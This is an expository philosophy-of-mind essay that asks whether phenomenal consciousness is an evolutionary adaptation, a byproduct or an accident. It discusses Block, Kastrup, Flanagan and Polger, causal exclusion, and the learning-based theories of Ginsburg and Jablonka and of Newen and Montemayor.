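# Why consciousness evolved, and whether it needs an adaptive function

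## What the puzzle is and what evolution can produce

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life, such as what it feels like to be in pain, see red or taste coffee. Presumably it feels like nothing to be a stone. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how such feeling relates to the brain, and biologists have joined them in asking the narrower question of why any animals feel anything. Biologists mostly explain a trait by finding out what it did for the ancestors that had it, but this is unusually hard to do for consciousness. People have responded to this difficulty differently. Some think consciousness has a use that nobody has yet identified, others think it has none, and a few, including the philosopher Thomas Nagel, think the standard theory of evolution leaves something out.

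When someone touches a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin fire, the signal runs to the spinal cord, and a reflex pulls the arm back, usually before the person feels any pain. Signals also reach the brain, and the person looks at the hand, swears, runs it under cold water and is careful around that stove for weeks. A physiologist can describe each of these steps as nerve cells acting on other nerve cells and on muscles. But the burn also hurts. To the person, the pain seems the main thing about the episode, yet it is hard to find a step in the physiologist's account where the pain has any effect.

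The puzzle comes from three claims, each of which looks reasonable until one sets it beside the others:

1. Striking inherited traits are there because they were useful to the ancestors who had them.
2. Consciousness is a striking inherited trait.
3. Whatever consciousness seems to do, brain processes could do without anyone feeling anything.

If consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must have given our ancestors some benefit they would otherwise have lacked. But if unconscious processes could have provided the same benefit, it is unclear what consciousness added.

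The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has written that consciousness, like other specialised features of living things, "has evolved because it confers selective advantage". *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015) calls this inference a fallacy. It compares two animals that search for food in exactly the same way, although their brains work out what to do by different steps. If both sets of steps use the same energy, the animals eat equally well and have the same number of young, so natural selection favours neither. The same would be true of a felt and an unfelt way of dealing with a hot plate.

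The three claims are logically consistent, though, because a thing can perform a function even if something else could perform it too. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, compares feeling to the water in a hydraulic computer. The water does something in that computer, even though an engineer might build an electrical machine that does the same sums without water. So a person can accept all three claims and hold that feeling happens to perform the function in us. That person must then explain what the function is and why our ancestors came to perform it with feeling.

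One can also attack the claim about unfelt processes directly. In *Introduction*, which opens a Royal Society journal issue on the evolutionary functions of consciousness, Fitch, Allen and Roskies consider an imagined being that behaves as we do but feels nothing (philosophers call it a zombie). It pulls its hand away and even says "ouch". But if the painfulness of pain plays a necessary part in learning to avoid the place where it happened, the zombie would go back and burn itself again, and its behaviour would not match ours. The argument depends on that assumption. Someone who finds the puzzle gripping will answer that learning, too, is a change in the connections between nerve cells, and will ask why that change has to hurt. Fitch and his co-authors admit that they may seem to be begging the question, and say they are willing to bet on future science.

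### Two meanings of "consciousness"

Part of the difficulty is verbal. Block's paper, the standard reference on this point, separates phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. After the burn, the fact that the plate is hot is available in this way, because the person can mention it, plan around it and warn somebody else.

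Access consciousness raises no special puzzle about evolution. An animal that can use what it senses to plan its next move will tend to do better than one that can't, and the definition of access consciousness includes that use. Phenomenal consciousness has no such definition. Block says he can't define it without circularity and can only point to examples, and we can't tell from the examples what the feeling contributes.

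Block argues that we can at least conceive of either feeling or access without the other. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. As a case of access without feeling, Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt these guesses unaided, so that knowledge of the line comes to mind without any visual experience. He thinks there are apparently no such people. As a case of feeling without access, he describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On his reading, the person heard the drill all along but gained access to the sound only at noon. The example is less convincing because one could equally say that the person felt nothing until noon and then misremembered.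 Fitch and his co-authors also point out that two distinct concepts may turn out to describe two aspects of one biological phenomenon.

Even so, the distinction undermines one argument about the function of consciousness. Patients with this kind of damage do not act of their own accord on what lies in the blind area, and they lack both access to that information and any feeling of seeing it. To conclude from this that the function of consciousness is to make information usable is to credit feeling with the obvious benefits of access. Block does not rule out that the patients lack access *because* they lack feeling, but he says this needs evidence of its own.

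From here on, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness, as it often does in writing about its evolution.

### How a trait becomes common

Evolution is change in the inherited make-up of a population over generations, and natural selection is only one of its causes. Darwin called selection "the main, but not the exclusive means of modification" and complained when people ignored this. Gould and Lewontin (1979) quote his protest in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, their famous attack on the habit of finding a use for every trait.

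An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted through natural selection because of something it does. Resistance to malaria is a clear example. People who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell variant of a blood gene survive malaria more often than people with none, so the variant became common where malaria was common, even though two copies cause a serious disease.

A byproduct is a trait that exists because it comes with something else that selection favoured. Our blood is red because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in it, is red. Selection favoured haemoglobin for carrying oxygen, and the colour came with it. Crabs and octopuses carry oxygen with a copper-based protein and have bluish blood, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Icefish Study Adds Another Color to the Story of Blood* (2019), some worms use green or purple pigments. Gould and Lewontin illustrate byproducts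 with an example from architecture. A dome set on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which they call spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so beautifully that a visitor might think the spaces were made for them. "Spandrel" has since become another word for a byproduct.

Byproducts can be conspicuous features as well as minor details like the colour of a fluid. Humans are the only primates with chins, and people have suggested that the chin helps us chew, speak or attract mates. Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, measured the skulls and jaws of 532 apes and humans and estimated how each measurement had changed since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Three of the nine measurements connected with the chin showed direct selection. They conclude that the chin came largely from selection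 for smaller front teeth and from changes in the skull that went with walking upright.

Traits also spread by luck. Robinson and his co-authors imagine a herd in which many of the striped animals happen to be grazing on the side of a volcano when it erupts. Stripes become rarer, although they did not affect which animals died. Biologists call such chance changes in gene frequency drift, and a trait that spread this way can be called an accident. Drift can carry a useless or even mildly harmful variant through a whole population, and it removes most new mutations, including beneficial ones.

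The Antarctic icefishes may be an example. They are the only vertebrates whose blood has neither red cells nor haemoglobin, and biologists who came across their colourless blood in the 1950s assumed it was an adaptation to the cold. Later work suggested that the loss was an accident. *Developmental constraint shaped genome evolution and erythrocyte loss in Antarctic fishes* reports that icefish blood carries less than a tenth as much oxygen as that of their red-blooded relatives, and that the heart uses about 22% of the fish's resting energy, against 5% or less in most temperate fishes. The loss would have killed them in most seas, but the lineage survived because very cold water holds a lot of oxygen. The question is still open, because *Vascular Expression of Hemoglobin Alpha in Antarctic Icefish Supports Iron Limitation* argues that doing without haemoglobin saved scarce iron, which would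 make the loss an adaptation.

Chance may have helped shape even the human braincase, which people usually credit to selection. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared 87 fossil and recent human skulls with the patterns that six evolutionary processes would produce. The main change in braincase shape on the line to modern humans, toward a higher and broader form, fitted a random walk far better than steady selection in one direction (model weights of 0.961 and 0.036, out of a total of 1). Drift produces a random walk, but selection that kept changing direction would look much the same. The result concerns skull shape and does not show that bigger brains were useless, but it does weaken the assumption that a striking trait must have been selected.

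Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term *exaptation* for a feature that helps an organism now but that selection did not build for its present role. In an example they took from Darwin, the skull bones of young mammals are unfused, which helps the head pass through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles also have unfused skull bones, even though they hatch from eggs, so the trait does not seem to have evolved to ease birth.

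Feathers are the better-known case. Gould and Vrba described a common scenario in which feathers first kept the animal warm, later perhaps helped it catch insects, and only then served for flight. They said that finding a small running dinosaur with feathers would settle whether feathers came before flight. Palaeontologists have since found feathered dinosaurs, and Fitch and his co-authors treat it as clear from the fossil record that feathers came first. Once birds were flying, selection reshaped their wing feathers for flight, so a modern flight feather combines an old trait with newer adaptations.

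Consciousness might also have arisen as a byproduct of some change in the nervous system and only later acquired a use. Its origin and its persistence would then need separate explanations. Robinson and his co-authors group this possibility with adaptation, because in both cases consciousness came to do something that selection favoured. They contrast both with the view that consciousness never did anything selection favoured.

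The claim that striking inherited traits were useful is therefore a rule of thumb with exceptions, though there can be good reasons to accept it in a particular case. For example, a complex trait that takes a lot of resources to build and run probably has some benefit, even if nobody knows what it is. But Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, notes that we have no independent evidence that consciousness is complex or takes a lot of resources, and suspects that we mistake its value to us for complexity. She would replace the question "what is the adaptive function of consciousness?" with "how did consciousness evolve?" This wider question is no easier, because anyone who calls a trait a byproduct has to explain what selection did favour and how the trait came with it.

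### Having effects and having a function

A trait's "function" can mean what it does in the organism now (its causal role) or the effect for which selection favoured it (its adaptive function), and confusing the two causes real problems here. For the heart they are the same, since it pumps blood and selection favoured ancestral hearts because they moved fluid around the body. For the ostrich's wings they differ. Its ancestors flew, but its wings cannot lift it and may now serve for display or for controlling body temperature.

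A trait can also have effects without having an adaptive function. Robinson and his co-authors give the example of the pinkish-grey colour of the human cortex. The colour reflects some light and absorbs the rest, and a surgeon who opens the skull can see it, but nobody's ancestors had more children because of it.

Consciousness could be like that. It might change what people do, for instance by leading them to write poems about pain or books about the mind, without any of this having helped their ancestors survive or reproduce. So it could be a byproduct or an accident and still have effects. But a trait with no effects at all cannot have an adaptive function, because selection acts on traits through their effects.

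Whether feeling has physical effects depends partly on what feeling is, and there are four main views of that. Dualism is the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Idealism is the view that reality is entirely mental and that matter is how it appears. Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter everywhere. Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or fixed by the physical. Physicalists usually also accept causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This claim turns the worry about the hot plate into an argument that the hurting does nothing.

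## The argument that consciousness does nothing if physicalism is true

Bernardo Kastrup, a computer scientist and philosopher who is himself an idealist, put the argument bluntly in *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an essay that the Institute of Art and Ideas published in 2020. He accepts that species evolve by natural selection. The liver makes bile and the pancreas makes insulin, both help us absorb nutrients, and he has no quarrel with the usual account of how we came to have those organs. By the same reasoning, if the brain produces consciousness, then consciousness should have helped our ancestors survive. Kastrup thinks physicalists can't say this, because of what they believe about matter. (He writes "materialism" for physicalism.) His argument goes like this:

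1. According to physicalism, matter has only quantitative properties. An electron has a certain mass, charge and spin, and once a physicist has given the numbers there is nothing more to say about what it is.
2. These quantities are what make things happen. Protons and electrons attract each other because of their charges.
3. Physics is causally closed, so the quantities are enough to account for everything that happens, including everything animals do.
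4. What red looks like, or what a Vivaldi sonata sounds like, is a quality and not a quantity.
5. So felt qualities do nothing. An animal would behave in the same way and have the same chance of surviving and reproducing without them, and natural selection cannot have favoured them.

On this reasoning, we should all be zombies. Since we are conscious and evolution happened, Kastrup concludes that physicalism is false and that consciousness was there from the beginning.

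To show that red is not a quantity, Kastrup cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Someone could have told her that red light oscillates about 430 trillion times a second, and she would still not have known what it is like to see red. The biologist Jerry Coyne attacked the essay in *Muddled philosopher* (2020), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, and quoted the philosopher Patricia Churchland's reply to this kind of example. She points out that a student who learns everything about pregnancy doesn't become pregnant, and nobody concludes that pregnancy isn't physical. Similarly, Keller would have had to be in a certain brain state to see red, and hearing a description of that state would not have put her in it. A defender of Kastrup can answer that the student at least knows what pregnancy is, whereas Keller seems to be missing a piece of knowledge about red. Even so, the defender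 needs a further argument to get from what Keller didn't know to what seeing red consists of.

Coyne also objects that physicalists never said everything was measurable. We know that we have livers because people have observed them, without needing to measure anything. He quotes the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s definition of physicalism, which doesn't mention quantities: everything is physical or "supervenes" on the physical (roughly, is fixed by it). Kastrup replied that this misses the point. We can see a liver without weighing it, but according to physicalism the liver itself consists of particles that physicists describe completely in numbers, and its colour arises only in the brain of someone looking at it.

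Kastrup is right that redness doesn't appear in the equations. But a physicalist only has to hold that the physical facts fix everything, and that doesn't require every true description of the world to use numbers. The brain process that a physiologist describes in terms of voltages might also be the experience of red. To rule this out, Kastrup needs a reason why one thing can't be both. In an interview for Mind Matters News' *The Evolution (or Not) or Consciousness* (2020), he said that consciousness cannot have evolved "by definition", but most physicalists would refuse the definition. Coyne's definition doesn't settle the matter either, because the physical facts could fix what we feel without our feelings having any effects. (Coyne adds that consciousness could have evolved as a byproduct, and Kastrup finds this incredible for something so remarkable.)

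### Zombies and the hardest problem

Physicalists can worry about this too. Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, defend conscious inessentialism, the claim that for any intelligent activity we perform consciously, something could in principle perform it without consciousness. This requires only that a zombie that behaves just like us be possible. They also discuss a stricter sort of zombie, which has the same brain states as a conscious person but feels nothing, and note that anyone who thinks mental states are brain states will deny that it is possible.

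Todd Moody objected that a whole planet of zombies could be recognised by its language, because creatures who had never felt pain or had a dream would have no reason to invent words for pain and dreaming. Flanagan and Polger answer with a story in which zombies sometimes bump into trees, so they learn to shout "Watch out!" at each other, and they come to call it "seeing" when a zombie has its eyes pointed the right way. Their speech centres stay active while they recharge at night, and in the morning they report the resulting narratives and call them "dreams". Flanagan and Polger admit that zombies would be extremely unlikely to develop such a vocabulary, and claim only that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out.

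That admission matters more than they suggest. If creatures without feelings would almost never come to talk about feelings, then our constant talk about them is some reason to think that our feelings affect what we say.

Having defended the possibility of zombies, Flanagan and Polger ask why we aren't zombies. Many philosophers think the hardest question is how brain states give rise to feelings. Flanagan and Polger think it is just as hard to say why evolution produced creatures that feel, and they call this the hardest problem in consciousness studies. They had looked "far and wide" and found no credible theory. One proposal was that consciousness is a single stream that passes only the most important information to the brain's control centre. This might explain why the brain filters information, but not why anyone feels the result. Another was that lust gets animals to mate. Male luna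 moths fly for miles toward a female's scent, and Flanagan and Polger see no reason why a felt desire would serve the moths better than an unfelt response to the chemical. A third was that feeling allows an animal to learn about dangers that its ancestors never met. Flanagan and Polger reply that computers learn too, and that people often learn without being aware of it.

They conclude that our kind of life may need consciousness even though intelligent life in general doesn't. They suspect that in human beings consciousness helps with learning and influences behaviour.

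The physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis goes further, arguing that at every step from a light-sensitive spot on some ancient animal's skin to the human eye, there was "a more promising alternative to consciousness", namely a more efficient unconscious mechanism that chance variation was at least as likely to produce. He points out that an embryo grows a brain, with all its connections, without consciously supervising the process. And he thinks an animal that has to deliberate is already in trouble, because it can get things wrong. But Tallis gives no evidence about which variations were likely, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it. A fixed mechanism also has an advantage over deliberation only while the animal's surroundings stay much the same.

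Thomas Nagel drew a larger conclusion in his book *Mind and Cosmos: Why the Materialist Neo-Darwinian Conception of Nature Is Almost Certainly False* (2012). His summary, *The Core of 'Mind and Cosmos'*, starts from two claims: evolution is responsible for the existence of conscious organisms, and a purely physical process can't explain their existence. It concludes that evolution must be more than a purely physical process. Nagel suggests that nature may contain further principles that tend toward order and toward minds. He doesn't bring in God or add souls to the physical world, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith notes in his London Review of Books review of *Mind and Cosmos*.

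In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini call this an overreaction, since standard evolutionary theory allows for traits that have no use. Their answer addresses only part of Nagel's worry. Even if someone found a use for consciousness, Nagel could still object that physics doesn't explain why there was any consciousness for selection to favour.

### Whether something unfelt could do the same job

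People often use two arguments at once here. When Coyne suggested that pleasure drives people to have sex and that pain keeps them away from danger, Kastrup replied that an unfelt process could easily do these things, and that under physicalism no experience can have any effects anyway. I'll call the first the replacement argument and the second the exclusion argument.

The replacement argument is that consciousness does nothing, since something unfelt could do its job. The heart, like Block's hydraulic computer, shows what is wrong with this inference. A machine could pump our blood, but our ancestors' hearts never competed with mechanical pumps. Selection can only favour one variant over others that actually arise, so zombies matter to the history of our species only if something like them once existed. Flanagan and Polger raise this point themselves when they ask whether zombie hominids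 ever existed and lost out to our ancestors.

Robinson and his co-authors distinguish two readings of the claim that consciousness is an adaptation. On the strong reading, nothing could do certain mental jobs without consciousness. On the weak reading, animals like us need consciousness for those jobs, though other beings might not. They compare consciousness with DNA. Organisms on Earth can't reproduce without DNA, but organisms elsewhere might copy themselves by some other means, and nobody concludes from this that DNA does nothing on Earth. If its premise is true, the replacement argument refutes the strong reading but not the weak one.

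The drawback of the weak reading is that it makes consciousness one contingent solution among several and doesn't tell us what consciousness contributes. We know what the heart contributes because blood stops flowing when the heart stops. Nobody has yet switched off feeling in a person while leaving all the other processing in the brain running, to see what goes wrong.

Machines are the usual examples of systems that perform the functions attributed to consciousness without being conscious. Kastrup lists three such functions: enabling attention, making memories feel different from present perceptions, and motivating us to do what helps us survive. He says programmers routinely build all three into "presumably unconscious" computers. Robinson and his co-authors add that we can explain everything such machines do without mentioning consciousness. In 2015 they still called human-level machine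 intelligence somewhat speculative, but machines have become much more capable since then. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...".

Machines would show that the job can be done without feeling only if we knew that they feel nothing, and people disagree about that. Kastrup (2023), in *AI won't be conscious, and here is why*, sees no reason to think that silicon computers will ever be conscious, but says he can't categorically refute the idea. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, considers both the possibility that near-future systems will be richly conscious and the possibility that they will have no experience at all. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, takes intelligence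 to be a matter of what a system can do. Better performance would then show that a system is more intelligent, but not whether it feels anything. Any machines that do feel aren't examples of doing the job without feeling. If none do, they are like the mechanical pump, in that they do the job another way, and consciousness may still be doing it in us.

### Whether physical causes are already enough

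The exclusion argument doesn't depend on machines or on imaginary rivals. It concerns the brains we actually have, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who aimed it mainly at other physicalists. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, sets it out as five claims that can't all be true:

- **Distinctness:** mental properties are not physical properties.
- **Causal closure:** physical events have sufficient physical causes.
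- **Efficacy:** mental events sometimes cause physical events, and do so because of their mental properties.
- **Exclusion:** no effect has more than one sufficient cause, except in cases of double causation, such as a prisoner whom two bullets from a firing squad hit at the same moment.
- **No systematic double causation:** the effects of our minds are not, as a rule, like the death of that prisoner.

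Suppose the painfulness of a burn makes someone swear. Swearing involves movements of the lips and tongue, which are physical events, so by causal closure some physical event in the nervous system was enough to cause them. By distinctness, the painfulness is not that event, so the movements had a second cause. By exclusion, this is possible only if the movements, like the prisoner's death, had two separate causes that were each enough to produce them. It is hard to believe that this is true of everything anyone has ever done because of pain. We can avoid the contradiction by dropping efficacy and saying that the painfulness played no part in the swearing, but then selection cannot have favoured the painfulness of pain.

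Kastrup's argument is a version of this one that bases distinctness on the contrast between qualities and quantities. It also needs exclusion, because physical quantities might be enough to produce an action while something else contributes to it as well. The argument could avoid relying on exclusion by claiming that physical events have *only* physical causes. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, most philosophers don't endorse that stronger principle, because it seems to rule out the view that a mental cause can work alongside a physical one.

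The evidence for causal closure comes from physics and neuroscience. Descartes thought the mind could change the direction in which bodies move without changing the total amount of motion. Leibniz argued that momentum, which includes direction, is also conserved, and in the nineteenth century Helmholtz added the conservation of energy. Neuroscientists have since traced many kinds of behaviour to processes in the brain. This evidence does not prove causal closure. Conservation laws apply to systems free of outside influence, and a dualist may say that the brain is not one. Neuroscientists are also a long way from tracing every movement to its causes. Still, nobody has found a case in which a feeling made a nerve cell fire without an adequate physical cause, and the burden of proof now lies mostly with people who think such cases exist.

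Exclusion is easier to doubt, because it would rule out many causes besides consciousness. The movements of the molecules in a heart are enough to explain where the blood goes. If pumping is distinct from those movements, then by the same reasoning pumping does nothing, and selection can't have favoured hearts for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same worry for geology and economics. Most people would say that something has gone wrong, since the pumping and the molecular movements aren't competing causes. Bennett gives the same answer on behalf of physicalists who regard mental and physical properties as distinct. On their view the physical facts guarantee the mental ones, so the two causes aren't independent, as two bullets hitting the same victim would be. She argues that dualists can't use this answer, because they think only a law of nature connects feelings to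 brains, and that law could have been different.

So a lot depends on whether feeling is related to the brain as pumping is related to the molecules of the heart. Someone who knew how all the molecules were moving could work out that the heart pumps, but it is much less clear that someone who knew everything about the nerve cells could work out that the burn hurts. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim came to hold that mental properties reduce to physical ones, except for the intrinsic features of conscious states. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk, in a review of the book, describes this as a rejection of physicalism.

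People who want to avoid the conclusion that consciousness does nothing have several ways out, and others accept it:

| View | What its holders reject |
|---|---|
| Pain simply is a certain brain process (identity theory) | Distinctness |
| Mental properties are distinct, but the physical facts guarantee them | Exclusion |
| Consciousness is nonphysical and affects the brain (interactionism) | Causal closure |
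| Consciousness is nonphysical, and both it and the brain are sufficient causes of what we do | No systematic double causation |
| The brain causes consciousness, which has no physical effects (epiphenomenalism) | Efficacy |
| Consciousness is a basic feature of matter (panpsychism) | Kastrup's premise that matter has only quantitative properties |
| Matter is how a mental reality appears (idealism) | The physicalist picture of matter as a whole |

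Those who think consciousness is a byproduct or an accident can hold almost any of these views, but they reject the assumption that a trait can evolve only if selection favours it.

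## The view that consciousness is an adaptation

Selection acts on traits through their effects, so anyone who thinks selection favoured consciousness has to explain how feelings can change what an animal does. Physicalists usually start by denying that feelings are separate from brain activity. If they aren't separate, brain activity can't make them redundant as causes of behaviour. Physicalists have developed this view in several ways, and each leaves something unexplained.

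### How a physicalist can give feelings effects

Identity theory, which the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s, holds that a pain is a certain brain process, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. Lightning splits trees because the discharge does, so the lightning makes no separate contribution that needs explaining. Similarly, if the pain of a burn is the process that makes someone guard the hand, then pain makes people guard their hands, and natural selection could have favoured it for that effect.

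Identity theory doesn't explain why that process hurts while others, such as the ones that regulate blood pressure, feel like nothing. An identity theorist may answer that this needs no explanation, just as there is no reason why lightning is an electrical discharge. But a physicist who knows enough about discharges can work out that they will flash and split trees, whereas nobody knows how to work out from a description of nerve cells that their activity will hurt. The theory also has trouble with other species. If pain is a process in a brain like ours, it is hard to see how an octopus, whose brain is very different, could be in pain.

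Functionalists avoid this trouble by defining pain as whatever state injury causes that makes the creature pull away, protect the wound and want the state to stop. An octopus could be in such a state. Functionalists can also reject the claim that unfelt processes could do everything felt ones do, because by their definition anything that did everything pain does would be pain. But this makes it true by definition that pain is useful, as with access consciousness, and critics suspect that functionalists have described access and called it feeling. The same suspicion applies to global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its subsystems at once. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, class the theory as functionalist and point out that it is a theory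 of conscious access, which may not cover all of phenomenal consciousness.

Illusionists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, deny that experiences have private inner qualities. On their view, the brain keeps track of its own activity in a simplified and misleading way, which makes pain seem to have an indescribable awfulness. This impression is what evolved, and it can affect behaviour as any other belief or perception can. That would explain why people talk so much about their feelings. Illusionists still have to explain how the brain produces the impression and why having it was useful. Critics add that a person who seems to herself to be in terrible pain *is* in terrible pain. If the impression is itself felt, illusionists still have to explain why we feel anything, and if it isn't, we feel nothing and only believe that we do.

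A physicalist who accepts one of these theories can say that feelings do things, but not yet what they did for our ancestors.

### Inferring an adaptation without knowing its use

Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, argue that we can infer from the structure of consciousness that it is an adaptation before we know what it is for. They argue that we should reason as biologists did about the ampullae of Lorenzini, small organs scattered over sharks' heads and connected to the nervous system. Biologists studied these organs for many years before finding out that they help sharks locate prey buried in mud. According to the biologist John Maynard Smith, nobody in that time considered that the organs might do nothing, because they were too complicated.

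Their main comparison is with the lateral line of fish, a row of sense organs along the body. Each organ sits in a channel open to the water and connects to a nerve. Biologists took the lateral line for an adaptation before they knew that it registers currents and pressure waves. Undirected variation would be very unlikely to produce so many parts and fit them together, and a structure that takes energy to build tends to decay once it stops being useful. Among hagfishes, for example, one group that spends much of its time buried in clay has lost the lateral line completely, while another, which may burrow less, sometimes keeps a remnant.

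Nichols and Grantham think consciousness has a similar layout, with many separate channels feeding one central system. Their evidence for a single system is that a person with a toothache who looks at a vase of roses has one experience that includes both. The evidence for separate channels comes from brain damage. The patients who guess correctly about lines they say they can't see still hear and feel touch normally, so only one route into consciousness seems to be blocked. Other patients deny feeling a touch on the hand but can guess facts about it, and there is a report of a similar condition in hearing. Some people say they see only in black and white but can tell some colours apart. Nichols and Grantham described the layout in abstract terms to a number of biologists, and all of them said they would expect such a system to be an adaptation. Nichols and Grantham suggest its function is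 to combine information from the different senses so that the animal can use all of it when it acts.

An obvious objection is that the brain may combine information before anyone feels anything. The complexity would then belong to access consciousness, and feeling might be a by-product, as the redness of blood is a by-product of haemoglobin. Nichols and Grantham answer that a critic who says this must show that access consciousness and feeling are separate systems. Nobody would argue that a fish's lateral line is not an adaptation because its complexity belongs to "the organ that monitors water currents", since the lateral line is that organ. If consciousness is part of how we get access to information, then selection shaped it for that job.

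The answer is fair to critics who raise only a bare possibility, but the evidence for the channels is weaker than it looks, because it consists mostly of patients' reports. A patient who had lost access to visual information would say the same things as one who had lost only the feeling of seeing. Nichols and Grantham set aside, in a footnote, the more thorough epiphenomenalism on which consciousness doesn't even affect what people report. The biologists' verdict doesn't help, because they were judging a set of input channels and a central mechanism, and would presumably have said the same if nobody had ever felt anything. Mikhalevich's complaint that we lack independent evidence of the complexity of consciousness therefore still stands, even though Nichols and Grantham offered some evidence 25 years before she made it.

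### Unlimited associative learning

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka have spent about two decades on the most detailed proposal about what consciousness is for. It starts from associative learning, in which an animal learns, for example, that a buzzer means food or that pressing a lever produces it. Simple associative learning is a poor sign of consciousness, because people can learn a surprising amount about things they don't consciously perceive, as the review *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* points out. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore look for a richer kind, which they call unlimited because there is practically no end to what an animal with it could learn. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, an animal has it only if it can learn in all of these ways:

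- It can tell apart new things that differ in how their features combine, such as apples that vary in colour, shape and smell.
- It can learn that the same thing is good in one situation, bad in another and neutral in a third.
- It can connect a cue with an outcome that comes some time later, which means holding the cue in memory.
- It can use what it has learned to learn something else, for instance that a light predicts the buzzer that predicts food.

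Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed the features that most scientists think a minimal living thing must have, such as a boundary, a metabolism and reproduction. He then looked for one capacity that requires all of them, and settled on open-ended heredity. Ginsburg and Jablonka list eight features that most researchers accept as signs of minimal consciousness, including perceiving an object as a whole while still making out its parts, valuing things flexibly, paying attention, telling oneself apart from the world, and making information available throughout the brain. They argue that an animal needs all eight for unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, describe such learning as a marker of the transition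 from non-conscious to conscious life.

The marker applies to lineages, not to every individual at every moment. A newborn baby can feel hungry long before it shows this kind of learning, because it is born with the brain organisation that evolved through selection for such learning. In that organisation, units for sensing, moving, remembering and evaluating all connect to a central unit that combines their results. Jablonka and Ginsburg say that it closely matches the architecture of global workspace theory.

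Researchers have found unlimited associative learning in every vertebrate they have tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, cuttlefish and squid. Fossils suggest that the brain structures this kind of learning requires first appeared in vertebrates and arthropods in the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago. The octopus and its relatives came roughly 250 million years later. On this evidence, consciousness evolved separately two or three times.

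If the theory is right, some of the benefits of this kind of learning are benefits of consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg add that conscious animals have goals that other organisms lack, because they try to satisfy needs they feel. It can be useful for a felt need not to match the state of the body. A thirsty antelope that drinks feels relief many minutes before its salt balance recovers, so it can leave a waterhole where predators gather. A badly injured animal may feel no pain while fear drives it to escape.

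Their 2025 paper extends the argument to other species. Leaf insects look like leaves in minute detail, and some rock with the foliage in a breeze. Bee orchids look and smell enough like female bees to attract males. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that such patterns could evolve only because predators, pollinators and mates perceived complex combinations of features and chose between them. They call this "mental selection" and say it would have been impossible without consciousness.

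The examples do show that some animals were telling good copies from bad ones. But a predator that ate the less convincing leaf insects would produce the same evolution whether or not it felt anything while hunting. We can infer feeling from fine discrimination only if we already accept that animals with this kind of learning are conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that minimal experience *consists* of the processes on their list working together. They admit to "some gap" between phenomenal consciousness and any description of behaviour and brain activity, but think that describing an animal that learns in this way is "as close as we can get" to describing a minimally conscious one in biological terms.

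Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, by contrast, thinks that a global workspace was widespread long before any animal felt anything, and that most species get by with something like blindsight, in which patients correctly guess what is in front of them without feeling that they see it. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, he attributes feeling only to some birds and mammals, and would say that the kind of learning they use to identify consciousness is a sign only of cognitive consciousness.

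The unlimited associative learning theory makes predictions that could turn out false. If an experimenter flashes a picture and immediately covers it with another, so that people don't consciously see the first one, they should be capable only of simpler kinds of learning about it. Patients with damage to the visual cortex should be incapable of unlimited associative learning about anything in their blind area. A failed prediction would count heavily against the theory. Successful predictions would show that in humans this learning goes together with awareness, but Humphrey could still say that access to the information, rather than the experience of it, makes the learning possible.

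### An alarm for the body

In their ALARM theory, also from the 2020s, Newen and Montemayor propose that the earliest consciousness served as an emergency signal that overrode everything else. The body usually keeps its temperature, water and oxygen within bounds by slow adjustments such as sweating. But sweating won't save an animal that suddenly finds itself somewhere far too hot, so a signal has to make it flee. Newen and Montemayor call this earliest consciousness basic arousal, a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and similar states without focused attention.

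Newen and Montemayor think two further forms of consciousness came later. General alertness is ordinary waking consciousness, in which an animal can choose which of several signals to attend to. Someone who notices smoke during a conversation can ignore the conversation and look for the source, and so can learn that smoke comes from fire. The function of general alertness is to allow this more precise learning and the decisions that draw on it. Reflexive consciousness is awareness of one's own or someone else's mental states, and its function is to help with long-term planning and life in complicated social groups. They treat it as general alertness directed at minds, not as a new kind of feeling.

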